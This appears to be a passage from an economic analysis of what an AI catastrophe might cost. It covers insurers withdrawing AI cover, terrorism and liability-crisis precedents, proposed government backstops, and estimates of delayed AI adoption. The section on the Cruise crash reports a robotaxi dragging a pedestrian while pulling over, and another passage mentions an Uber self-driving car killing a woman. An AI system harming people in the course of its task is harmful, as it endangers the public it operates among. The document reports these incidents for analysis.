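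The timing of the recovery also suggests that the national effect was modest. GAO reported in May 2002 that the American economy had rebounded more strongly than expected. This was six months before the Act, when many businesses still could not buy terrorism cover. Low interest rates were helping, so the economy might have grown faster with a working insurance market, but it started growing again without one.

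By a rough calculation, including losses from the gap in insurance cover could raise the multiple from 3.0 to 4.2. This assumes that the gap cost 0.4 percent of GDP, as Hubbard and Deal predicted for 2008, throughout the fourteen months before the Act. In an economy of $11 trillion, the loss would be about $51 billion, or $57 billion in 2006 dollars. This is a high estimate, because most exclusions took effect only in 2002 and the forecast allowed years for the damage to build up. The calculation also assumes that the $109 billion estimated by Rose and colleagues includes none of this loss.

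### The loss without government action

All these estimates describe an economy that the government was helping. The Federal Reserve put $100 billion into the banking system after the attacks disrupted payments between banks, and by June 2003 it had cut its main interest rate to 1 percent. Rose and Blomberg cite the economist Jeffrey Lacker's suggestion that share prices might have fallen much further, and the crisis might have spread through the financial system, if the Federal Reserve had acted less aggressively. According to the Senate Budget Committee, Congress quickly approved $20 billion that the president had requested, with the promise of another $20 billion.

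Some of this would have happened anyway. The Federal Reserve had been cutting rates since January 2001, and the first of Bush's tax cuts became law that June. Nobody can say how much of the later recovery was a response to the attacks.

The studies offer only weak evidence of how much the policy response reduced the loss. Rose and colleagues modelled the shocks without the response and found a loss of $109 billion, while the estimates of $56 billion to $94 billion include it. The difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of the response's effect, because the methods and periods differ. The $109 billion may also reflect some of the response, because Rose and colleagues measured the fall in air travel when the government was already supporting the airlines.

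The missing comparison matters most for aviation, because nobody knows how long planes would have stayed grounded, or how many other businesses would have suffered, if governments had let insurers cancel airlines' cover. The property market is more informative because Congress left it without a backstop for over a year.

A multiple of 20 would have required about $930 billion of lost GDP, in 2006 dollars. Government action would therefore have had to prevent more than $800 billion of losses, about 7 percent of a year's GDP. Rose and Blomberg conclude that monetary and fiscal policy reduced the losses significantly, but they don't estimate by how much.

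## What would be lost if insurers withdrew from AI?

Insurers dropped terrorism cover after the attacks of 2001. They have begun to withdraw AI cover before any catastrophe, and businesses have kept using more AI. A sudden withdrawal after a disaster would do more harm than the current one, but the precedents suggest that lost output would be in the hundreds of billions of dollars, well short of several trillion.

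### The market in late 2026

Most AI cover is still silent, meaning that the policy does not mention AI. Trout and colleagues found this in March 2026, and it was still true of most insurers' policies in September, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude AI explicitly from general liability policies, which pay for harm that a business does to others. They can do so with three standard exclusions from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which also drafted the terrorism exclusion of 2001. According to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. A second applies only to personal and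 advertising injury, and a third only to injury and damage from a firm's products or finished work.

The wording of AI exclusions is open to dispute. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that ISO's definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". Lyons gives the example of an AI camera system that wrongly passes a whole run of defective goods, leading to thousands of claims instead of one. A court might have to decide whether "pass" is a response. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed a much wider exclusion, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a company could lose its cover under that wording just because a plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint.

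State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, according to an April 2026 report in The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurance groups have filed requests, but Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, notes that not all have used the exclusions. AIG, a large insurer, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it.

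Few exclusions appear to be in force. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records in August, and *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports thousands of policies in September. If each record is one policy, about one in 2,500 of the roughly six million US businesses with employees has an exclusion. The count may be incomplete, but even ten times as many exclusions would affect less than half of 1 percent of these businesses.

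CSIS also reproduces a chart that makes the gap look far larger, marking 90 of the 112 combinations of 14 kinds of AI risk and eight types of business insurance as excluded. But a company needs only one policy to cover a given risk. If each risk were covered by exactly one type of policy, 98 combinations would be excluded and there would still be no gap. The more useful finding is that some of the risks are excluded from all eight types of insurance.

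A small market exists for insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Munich Re has sold a policy since 2018 that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. The start-ups Armilla and AIUC offer limits of up to $25 million and $50 million respectively. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were covering some types of AI risk and excluding others. The comparison relied on insurers' public statements, so its results are an upper limit on what the contracts would pay.

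Very little of this cover is meant for a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because of accumulation risk. A business could therefore buy a good AI policy and still have no protection against the kind of event that causes $100 billion of damage.

John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer added that AI would be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Brokers are paid to arrange cover, so they have an interest in keeping it broad. But Josephine Wolff, who studies cyber insurance at Tufts University, similarly says in *Tufts Now* that an insurer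 may struggle to prove that an attacker used AI. Doyle also said there had been very few claims so far.

### How missing cover would reduce activity

A missing policy does not stop a machine or a program from working. It reduces output only if somebody then refuses to buy, lend or approve, or if the firm ties up money that it would otherwise have invested. The evidence that this happens with AI is uneven:

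| Route | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|
| Customers refuse uninsured suppliers | Inferred from general business practice |
| Lenders refuse or call in loans | Inferred from terrorism cover after 2001 |
| Boards and purchasing departments refuse approval | Inferred; surveys show worry about errors |
| Firms hold capital to insure themselves | Documented for AI developers |
| Victims cannot collect | Liability caps documented; unpaid victims inferred |

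Business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they have the right insurance, according to CSIS. Some AI companies seem to expect the same treatment. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became an AIUC policyholder in February 2026. Its purchase suggests that a company may find insurance useful for winning customers, but does not show that it would have lost them without it.

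Trout and colleagues base their argument about loans on what happened to property and aviation in 2001. The comparison is weaker for AI, because a subscription to an AI model doesn't secure a loan the way a building usually does. A lender might care more about insurance for a robot factory or a fleet of driverless cars.

Trout and colleagues also expect purchasing departments to refuse uninsured AI systems, but the business leaders in the survey they cite attributed their caution to errors and malfunctions.

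Self-insurance is the best-documented response. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, far less than the claims against it. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves with investors' money or through a *captive*, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself.

Self-insurance is expensive because a company must hold the whole reserve itself. Consider a hypothetical company that faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $50 million loss. An insurer with many such customers might charge it $750,000 a year. Without insurance, the company would have to keep $50 million in safe assets to cover the loss. If those assets earn 4 percent and its own projects earn 10 percent, it gives up $3 million a year in returns, on top of an average annual loss of $500,000. A large company could manage this, but a small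 one would have to drop the project or run it with neither insurance nor a reserve.

If a company runs an AI project uninsured, output doesn't fall, but the risk moves to whoever the project might harm. AI suppliers already limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, although OpenAI and its main rivals do protect customers against some intellectual property claims. Under that cap, a customer who paid $100,000 and lost $5 million could recover only $100,000. If that loss bankrupts the customer, the people it harmed may get nothing. Trout warns that a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt the AI developers too.

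Insurers' withdrawal can therefore cause harm that barely shows up in GDP. But uncompensated losses can also reduce output if they force a business to close.

### Why insurers could leave suddenly

An insurer that expects a disaster once in a thousand years will charge very little to cover it, and under silent cover it charges nothing. The insurer in the earlier example has 1,000 customers who all use one AI model and would together claim $5 billion if it failed. If the chance of failure is one in 1,000 each year, claims cost an average of $5 million a year, or $5,000 per customer. If a disaster elsewhere persuades the insurer that the chance is one in 50, the average cost rises to $100 million a year, or $100,000 per customer. The insurer would then have good reason to multiply its price by twenty or stop selling, even if it had never paid a claim.

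Claims make a withdrawal worse by using up insurers' capital. An insurer has to hold capital in proportion to the risks it takes, so after a heavy loss it must raise more capital or sell less insurance. Investors are least willing to provide money when nobody knows whether the fault that caused the loss is still there. AI claims could also arrive together, and the insurer's other customers might be running the same model.

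How soon insurers withdrew would depend on when their reinsurance contracts came up for renewal. After a serious AI failure in the autumn, reinsurers could exclude AI from the contracts they renew on January 1, as they excluded terrorism after September 11.

Insurers could act faster than in 2002 because they already have many of the approvals they need, though they would generally have to wait for each policy to come up for renewal. But every exclusion that takes effect before a disaster leaves less cover to withdraw afterwards. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers start excluding AI catastrophes now, so that their customers notice the gap and prepare for it. If customers did, a disaster would be less of a shock, though the economy would already have borne part of the cost through abandoned projects.

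### Could insurers pay for a $100 billion disaster?

Trout and colleagues expect an AI catastrophe to strain the insurance industry if losses reach the low tens of billions of dollars. The industry as a whole has far more capital than that. American property and casualty insurers held more than $1 trillion at the end of 2024, and the broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers at about $715 billion. The two figures partly overlap because some groups sell both insurance and reinsurance.

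Insurers would probably have to pay for only part of the damage. Parametrix expected them to cover 10 to 20 percent of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. At that share, a $100 billion disaster would cost them $10 billion to $20 billion, or at most about 2 percent of American insurers' capital. They covered roughly three-quarters of the losses from September 11, and at that share they would pay $75 billion, or about 7 percent of their capital. The insured loss in 2001 was about $33 billion, or 11 percent of the roughly $300 billion of capital that American insurers then had. The industry survived that larger relative loss, but insurers stopped covering terrorism afterward.

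Natural disasters have cost insurers more than $100 billion worldwide in each of several recent years, yet insurers still sell storm cover. They have long records of storms, charge for the risk, and can offset losses in Florida with premiums from Japan. For AI, they have almost no loss record, have mostly charged nothing for the risk, and cannot be sure that a catastrophe would spare any country or industry.

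Insurers' capital also has to cover every house, car and factory they insure, so they will commit only a little of it to AI. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that ends up as "1,000 or 10,000 losses". The limits on offer reflect this caution. If 1,000 companies each bought a $50 million policy and all claimed in full, insurers would owe $50 billion, the point at which Trout and colleagues think private insurance stops working. Insurers' reluctance would therefore limit cover well before the industry ran out of money.

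### What 2026 can and cannot tell us

The insurance exclusions of 2026 have not visibly slowed the use of AI so far, which suggests that missing insurance does not strongly deter businesses from using it. Trout and colleagues expected business spending on frontier AI, which grew rapidly in 2025, to grow even faster in 2026. Phillips cites a McKinsey finding that 88 percent of organisations regularly use AI in at least one part of their business, but McKinsey published it in 2025, before ISO's exclusions took effect.

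Perhaps insurance has little effect on whether companies develop or use AI. AI developers have the largest gap between their insurance and the claims against them, and they have kept expanding anyway. A survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) also supports this view. About a third named a shortage of skilled staff as a major obstacle to using generative AI and about a third named poor data, and insurance would solve neither problem.

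The same survey found that most businesses want AI cover and would pay at least 10 percent more for it, a finding Trout and colleagues cite. This is weak evidence that missing cover keeps businesses from adopting AI. The Geneva Association, which ran the survey, is the insurance industry's think tank. The respondents help buy insurance for a living, and they could say yes without committing to buy anything. For a company that pays $200,000 a year in premiums, 10 percent is $20,000, which may be much less than a proper AI policy would cost. Firms that had already had serious trouble with AI were also keener on cover, so the demand may come disproportionately from customers insurers would rather avoid.

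A second explanation is that silent cover still protects most firms. This is supported by the small number of exclusions in force and by the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who observe that existing policies are already paying some AI claims. If so, the effect of withdrawal has not been tested in 2026, because insurers have mostly secured the right to withdraw without using it.

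Or the effect may be delayed, because policies change only at renewal and most clients have not checked whether theirs still covers AI, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). A firm that doesn't know it has lost its cover has no reason to change its plans. It may find out only when it makes a claim, as Meta did in February 2026, when a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of its insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction.

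The second explanation has the best support, and it is compatible with the third. It also means that the steady growth of AI in 2026 can't show that a real withdrawal would be harmless. Policies renew on different dates and states approved the exclusions at different times, so researchers could compare AI use at firms that lost cover in the spring with AI use at similar firms whose policies ran until the autumn. This would directly measure the effect of losing cover on AI use.

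### The liability crisis of the mid-1980s

American insurers also withdrew from much of the liability market in 1985 and 1986, though no single disaster prompted it. They had cut their prices in the early 1980s, when high interest rates let them make money by investing premiums. Interest rates then fell while claims over asbestos and pollution grew. Premiums for general liability insurance roughly tripled between 1984 and 1987. Some buyers, including nurse-midwives, day-care centres and towns, had trouble finding cover at any price. ISO drafted a broad pollution exclusion, much as it has now drafted exclusions for AI.

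Vaccines are the clearest example of a product that almost disappeared. In 1984, two of the three companies selling the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in the United States stopped supplying it because parents were suing over alleged side effects. Federal health officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses. A dose had cost well under a dollar at the start of the decade, but by 1986 the remaining company, Lederle, was charging $11.40 and setting aside $8 of that for lawsuits. Congress responded that year with a compensation scheme for injured children, which it later financed with a tax on each dose.

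The light aircraft industry is a more doubtful case. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, blaming the cost of liability, and started again after Congress limited lawsuits over old aircraft in 1994. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 light aircraft and other general aviation planes in 1978 and only 928 in 1994, but most of the fall came before the worst of the insurance crisis. Shipments were already down to about 2,000 in 1985. Recession, expensive fuel and a large stock of used planes explain much of that earlier fall.

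Both examples also mix the effect of missing insurance with the effect of the lawsuits that made insurance hard to get. Even a fully insured vaccine maker would have faced high premiums, because those premiums had to pay for the claims. The two effects would also be hard to separate after an AI disaster, since a firm might drop a product for fear of being sued and then blame its insurer.

Surveys at the time did not establish how common such withdrawals were. In 1987 the Conference Board, a business research group, asked risk managers at 232 large companies about product liability, and most reported little effect on their business. A year later it asked chief executives, and almost half said their companies had stopped selling some products. The second result may be high because a company that had discontinued only one product could answer yes.

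The American economy grew by more than 3 percent a year in 1985, 1986 and 1987, despite the insurance crisis. It might have grown slightly faster with a normal insurance market, but the crisis did not cause a recession. Groups of large companies founded two insurers, ACE in 1985 and XL in 1986, to supply the cover they could no longer buy. Both became large commercial insurers.

### Putting a number on withdrawal

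Hubbard and Deal's forecast for missing terrorism cover was a loss of 0.4 percent of GDP. Applied to a $30 trillion economy for the fourteen months that Congress took to create a backstop, it gives:

$30 trillion × 0.004 × (14 ÷ 12) = $140 billion

If the gap lasted five years, the loss would be $600 billion. AIUC's estimate of the drag from weak AI insurance, about $300 billion over its first five years, falls between the two other figures. All three come from work by or for people who stand to gain from selling insurance, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. They equal 5 to 20 percent of a $3 trillion loss.

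A lack of cover could affect AI more than it affected property. By the time of a disaster, companies might rely on AI so heavily that they could not quickly return to older methods, and an insurer's refusal could then stop production that did not previously involve AI. But for withdrawal alone to cost $3 trillion, it would have to keep output about 1.9 percent below its baseline for five years. That is almost five times the effect Hubbard and Deal predicted, and it would last more than four times as long as terrorism cover was missing.

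Trout and colleagues argue that withdrawal could also magnify the other reactions, because a firm already nervous about AI might give it up once it lost its insurance.

### What a backstop would change

The main AI proposals are modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which has three layers: private insurance, industry money and government support. Nuclear operators pay into the industry layer only after an accident, so that money isn't held in advance. The government layer is less firm than the other two, because the act limits what the industry owes and commits Congress only to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

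An AI version might have about $500 million of private insurance and an industry layer in the low tens of billions, according to CSIS's account of the plan by Trout and colleagues. If the industry layer were $20 billion, a $100 billion disaster would leave the government to cover $79.5 billion. Developers could provide the industry layer through a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. Trout argues that members of a mutual have good reason to check on one another and to pay for safety research, since an accident at one would hurt them all. If developers refused to form one, he suggests, the government could require them to buy cover and force insurers to provide it through a joint pool.

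That shared fate is also the weakness of an AI mutual. More than 90 US reactors can split the cost of a nuclear accident, but the country has only a handful of leading AI developers. Five members would owe $4 billion each, just as customers and investors were leaving all of them. Catastrophe bonds, which pass losses to investors, would avoid this by collecting the money in advance, but they are expensive.

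CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered backstop now and phase it in. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes licensed auditors for AI, funded CSIS's paper. CSIS acknowledges that AI differs from nuclear power because the locations of reactors are known, while a faulty model could be in use at thousands of businesses at once. The law would therefore have to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large it must be, and who decides. Unclear terms can delay payment for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug maker Merck and its insurers fought over whether the attack was an act of war, and they settled their $1.4 billion dispute only in January 2024.

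A backstop would change who pays for the direct damage, but not the amount. It could keep insurers in the market and prevent most of the output loss from withdrawal, estimated above at $140 billion to $600 billion, but it would do much less to reduce fear. Price-Anderson, the US nuclear liability law, was in force when the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. American utilities still ordered no new reactors for decades, partly for economic reasons that predated the accident.

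The main objection is moral hazard, the loss of care that Trout and colleagues associate with the terrorism backstop. They prefer Price-Anderson because the industry pays before the government does. Trout adds that insurance can make careless firms more careful, because insurers inspect their customers and charge more for bad risks. He thinks these firms include AI developers, who are racing one another and could not pay for a catastrophe anyway.

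Abraham and Sharkey think that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because a private market will grow as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that the backstop would then never pay out and would cost nothing. This overlooks the objection that firms may take less care once the government promises public money, even if it never has to pay.

Even a small change in firms' behaviour could cancel the benefit of a backstop. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $3.1 trillion in total and a backstop would reduce that by $140 billion, or 4.5 percent. If firms then became careless enough to make the disaster 5 percent more likely, the expected loss would be higher than without the backstop. If the backstop saved $600 billion, the disaster would have to become 24 percent more likely to cancel the benefit. The government could reduce this risk by attaching conditions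 to the backstop, such as security standards that developers must meet to qualify.

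## What would slower adoption cost?

After a disaster, a company might put off using AI because it has lost its insurance, its customers are frightened, or a regulator forbids it. The economy then goes without the extra output that AI would have produced. If every American company stopped using AI for two years, the loss over five years might be about $1.6 trillion. That figure assumes AI is on course to raise US output by 5.4 percent in ten years. With a low estimate of AI's benefits, the loss is about $250 billion.

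### Calculating the cost of a delay

The loss in any year depends on how much AI would have added to GDP without the disaster and how much it adds after it:

loss = GDP without AI × (expected gain − actual gain)

Suppose US GDP starts at $30 trillion and grows by 2 percent a year without AI. AI adds 0.54 percent of GDP each year, for a total gain of 5.4 percent after ten years. At the start of the third year, a disaster makes every company switch off its AI systems for two years. When they switch the systems back on in year five, they are two years behind where they would have been.

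| Year | GDP without AI | Expected gain | Actual gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.6 trillion | 0.54% | 0.54% | None |
| 2 | $31.2 trillion | 1.08% | 1.08% | None |
| 3 | $31.8 trillion | 1.62% | 0% | $0.52 trillion |
| 4 | $32.5 trillion | 2.16% | 0% | $0.70 trillion |
| 5 | $33.1 trillion | 2.70% | 1.62% | $0.36 trillion |

The losses add up to about $1.6 trillion. Discounting later losses by 3 percent a year lowers the total to $1.4 trillion in today's money.

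Few disasters would stop every company, and companies might catch up afterwards. The next table varies these assumptions. It also shows the loss over the five years after the disaster (years three to seven), which is closer to the period in Trout and colleagues' claim.

| What happens | Loss in years 1–5 | Loss in years 3–7 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies stop for two years | $1.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
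| Companies with half of the gain stop for two years | $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Companies keep the AI they have but add none for two years | $0.9 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| All stop for two years, then catch up fully in year five | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| All stop for two years, but AI's gain is a tenth as large | $0.16 trillion | $0.23 trillion |
| Companies keep the AI they have but add none for ten years | $1.1 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

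Companies that stay two years behind in adopting AI together keep losing almost $0.4 trillion a year. They might catch up and avoid these continuing losses by adopting the better models that developers had built in the meantime.

The ten-year freeze is the case closest to the lost decade that Trout and colleagues fear, and it costs $2.7 trillion in the five years after the disaster. Delay alone could therefore explain most of a $3 trillion loss, if AI's gains match the International Monetary Fund's upper figure and companies hold back for that long.

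### How much does AI add to output?

The 5.4 percent figure comes from *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025). They start from earlier simulations for Britain, in which AI raised *total factor productivity* (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by 1.3 to 3.4 percent in ten years. They then adjust this range for each country's exposure (the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect) and its score on the AI Preparedness Index, which AIUC used for its $200 billion estimate. The adjusted range for the United States is 1.5 to 4.3 percent.

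They then put these gains into a general equilibrium model of the world economy. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so companies add capital and output rises by more than productivity does. After ten years, US output is 1.8 percent higher in the low case and 5.4 percent higher in the high case. AIUC described the 5.4 percent as the IMF's mainline estimate, although it is the optimistic end of the range, possibly because Cerutti and colleagues call both cases "baseline" scenarios. In the low case, the two-year stop would cost about $0.5 trillion in the first five years instead of $1.6 trillion.

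Cerutti and colleagues present their results as scenarios, not forecasts. Their model has no unemployment and takes the pace of adoption as given. The gains also arrive sooner than equal yearly steps would imply. In the high case, world output rises 2.4 percent in the first five years and nearly 4 percent in ten, so an early stop would cost somewhat more than the tables show.

Other economists disagree much more widely. Cerutti and colleagues compare an estimate by Daron Acemoglu with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both estimates multiply the same ingredients:

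| Ingredient | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Part of that work where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved on that work | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of total costs (implied) | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain in ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is almost ten times as high as Acemoglu's because it combines three higher assumptions: that AI can affect three times as much work, that using it is profitable about twice as often, and that it saves 50% more. If output rises by about a quarter more than productivity, as in the IMF's model, the two-year stop would cost about $250 billion on Acemoglu's estimate and $2.5 trillion on Aghion and Bunel's.

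Acemoglu first circulated his estimate in 2024 and took the savings from experiments with earlier models, so it is now outdated as a forecast. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish on their own has been doubling about every four months, which makes a 20 percent share of work look too low. At the high end, the Barcelona research institute IEMed reports that OECD economists estimated AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity in the G7 countries if adoption is high. At that pace, the two-year stop would cost about $3.8 trillion.

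Economic statistics do not yet show what slower adoption would cost. In April 2026 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that macroeconomic data did not yet reflect the adoption of AI, as Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026) reported. Low use may be part of the reason. In August 2025 the US Census Bureau found that only about one company in ten had recently used AI to produce goods or services. Cerutti and colleagues also note that productivity can fall at first while an economy adjusts to a new technology, as it did when factories moved from steam to electricity.

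If AI has added little so far, switching it off tomorrow would cost little, but that cost would grow as companies come to depend on it. On the IMF's high path, a complete two-year stop costs $1.2 trillion if it covers years three and four, and $3.3 trillion if it covers years eight and nine.

### Nuclear power after its accidents

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is a precedent for a lost decade, even though it did little direct harm to people. Official investigators found no injuries, and people living nearby received on average less radiation than they normally get in two days.

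American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Koomey and Hultman (2011) report that the last order came in 1978 and that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) report in *Three Mile Island* that about 40 percent of all cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

Koomey and Hultman blame the economics. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year to about 3 percent after the oil shocks of the 1970s, leaving utilities with far more power stations than they needed. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which made projects that take years to build extremely expensive. A 1978 law also opened the industry to independent producers, and investors in competitive markets had to bear cost overruns that utilities used to pass on to customers.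 Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no accident like Three Mile Island.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, give the accident much more of the blame. They use *synthetic control*, comparing the United States with a weighted mix of other countries whose reactor building followed a similar path before 1979. They conclude that without the accident the country could have had 200 more reactors and, by replacing coal and gas, avoided $8 trillion to $14 trillion in health costs by 2020. They also note that utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.

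Those cancellations came when utilities had plenty of spare capacity and interest rates were near their peak, so the accident can't account for all of them. The estimate of trillions also depends on Poberejsky and Gex's assumptions that research would have made reactors about three times as powerful and that nuclear power would now supply about 94 percent of the grid. The accident probably deepened and prolonged a decline that had already begun. Its effect is clearest at Three Mile Island, where the undamaged reactor did not restart until 1985. It then ran until 2019, according to Physics Today.

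Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, find that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately and permanently after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. Almost all of the fall was in democracies. By extending the earlier trend, they estimate that the world has 389 fewer plants than it would have had, a figure reported in Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. They calculate that air pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead has caused the loss of 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States.

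Makarin and colleagues caution against taking the 318 million literally. The American part is especially doubtful because US utilities ordered no new plants after 1978. The plants that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered years before, so openings would have stopped even without the Chernobyl accident. Poberejsky and Gex attribute many of the same unbuilt reactors to Three Mile Island, so the two estimates can't be added together.

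Closures of working plants give better evidence, because researchers can observe what replaced them. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data on power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures. Coal plants and imported electricity filled most of the gap, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost is the value of lives lost to air pollution. Their 2019 working paper put the cost higher, at about $12 billion.

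After the Fukushima accident, Japan suspended its reactors and power companies burned expensive imported fuel instead. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in cities with 28 percent of the population. They compare these deaths with a projected 130 from radiation and about 1,232 from the evacuation in a Cato Institute brief, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. They conclude that giving up nuclear power has contributed to more deaths than the accident. The evacuation deaths also resulted from the response to the accident, so radiation accounts for a small part of the toll.

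These studies confirm that a reaction can do more harm than an accident, but they are weak evidence for trillions in lost output. Germany's economy was producing about €3 trillion a year, so even €8 billion is less than 0.3 percent of GDP, and most of it is the value of lives rather than lost production. Factories and offices kept running on electricity from coal. A company that gave up AI could also return to its earlier methods, and its loss would depend on how much better AI had become than those methods.

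### The Cruise crash

A suspension and a company's withdrawal have already followed one small AI accident. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing public safety (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The injury was one reason. Another was that Cruise, according to the DMV's order, had met DMV officials the day after the crash and failed to disclose that the car had tried to pull over. Cruise had been operating in four cities and planned to reach more than a dozen in 2024, according to The Robot Report. Instead, it halted its driverless cars nationwide,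 and in December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business (GM, 2024).

GM gave other reasons for leaving, citing the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle unit*. Cruise was losing money before the crash, so GM might have closed it anyway. But the crash set Cruise back more than a year against its competitors, which gave GM less reason to keep funding it.

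The damage to the economy is hard to measure and is easily exaggerated. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. It had spent most of that money before the crash, and it kept some of what it had paid for by moving Cruise's engineers to its driver-assistance systems. GM also expected to save more than $1 billion a year, which it could spend on something else. The loss to the economy is the value of the rides Cruise would have provided, minus the value of whatever replaced them.

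Other companies provided many of those rides. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was giving about 10,000 driverless rides a week in mid-2023 and more than 250,000 by April 2025, and it has continued to grow. The California DMV had suspended only Cruise, so people in San Francisco could still take a robotaxi. The hostility spread a little, and in February 2024 a crowd in the city set fire to an empty Waymo car, but the service continued.

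Something similar had happened in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Arizona. Uber stopped its tests and, in 2020, sold its self-driving business. Toyota and Nvidia paused their own road tests and later resumed them. In both cases, the company that had the accident left the business and the industry kept growing.

But robotaxi companies build largely separate systems. The DMV could act against Cruise alone because Waymo's cars did not run on Cruise's software. If a widely used AI model caused a disaster, customers might not know which products contained it, and regulators would find it much harder to stop only the faulty systems.

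### Would the public turn against AI?

Many Americans were uneasy about AI even without a catastrophe. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50 percent said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Nuclear power had much more public support before the Three Mile Island accident. In polls by CBS News and the New York Times, 69 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in 1977, compared with 46 percent just after the accident.

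People may dislike a technology and still use it. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, many of whom presumably share the worries recorded in polls. Polls are therefore better evidence that voters would support new rules than that they would stop using AI. Nuclear power was more vulnerable to a change in public opinion, because nobody can build a reactor without a permit and opponents can fight each permit.

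The public mood before an accident can also affect the response. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened less than two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. After the accident, the public demanded and got stricter regulation. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who want to influence AI policy after an accident should start shaping media coverage before it, perhaps with realistic fiction.

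Fear may change policy most when an organised group can use it. Makarin and colleagues find that after Chernobyl, American fossil-fuel companies gave more to politicians, and their donations became linked to votes against nuclear power. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, though they showed no unusual interest in other safety issues.

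Nuclear power competed with coal and oil. AI has no single comparable rival, but workers in many occupations fear it will replace them, and they could use a disaster to argue for limits they already wanted. AI companies are richer and more politically active than reactor builders were. They would probably resist a general ban, though they might welcome strict rules that hurt smaller competitors.

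### What would a delay save?

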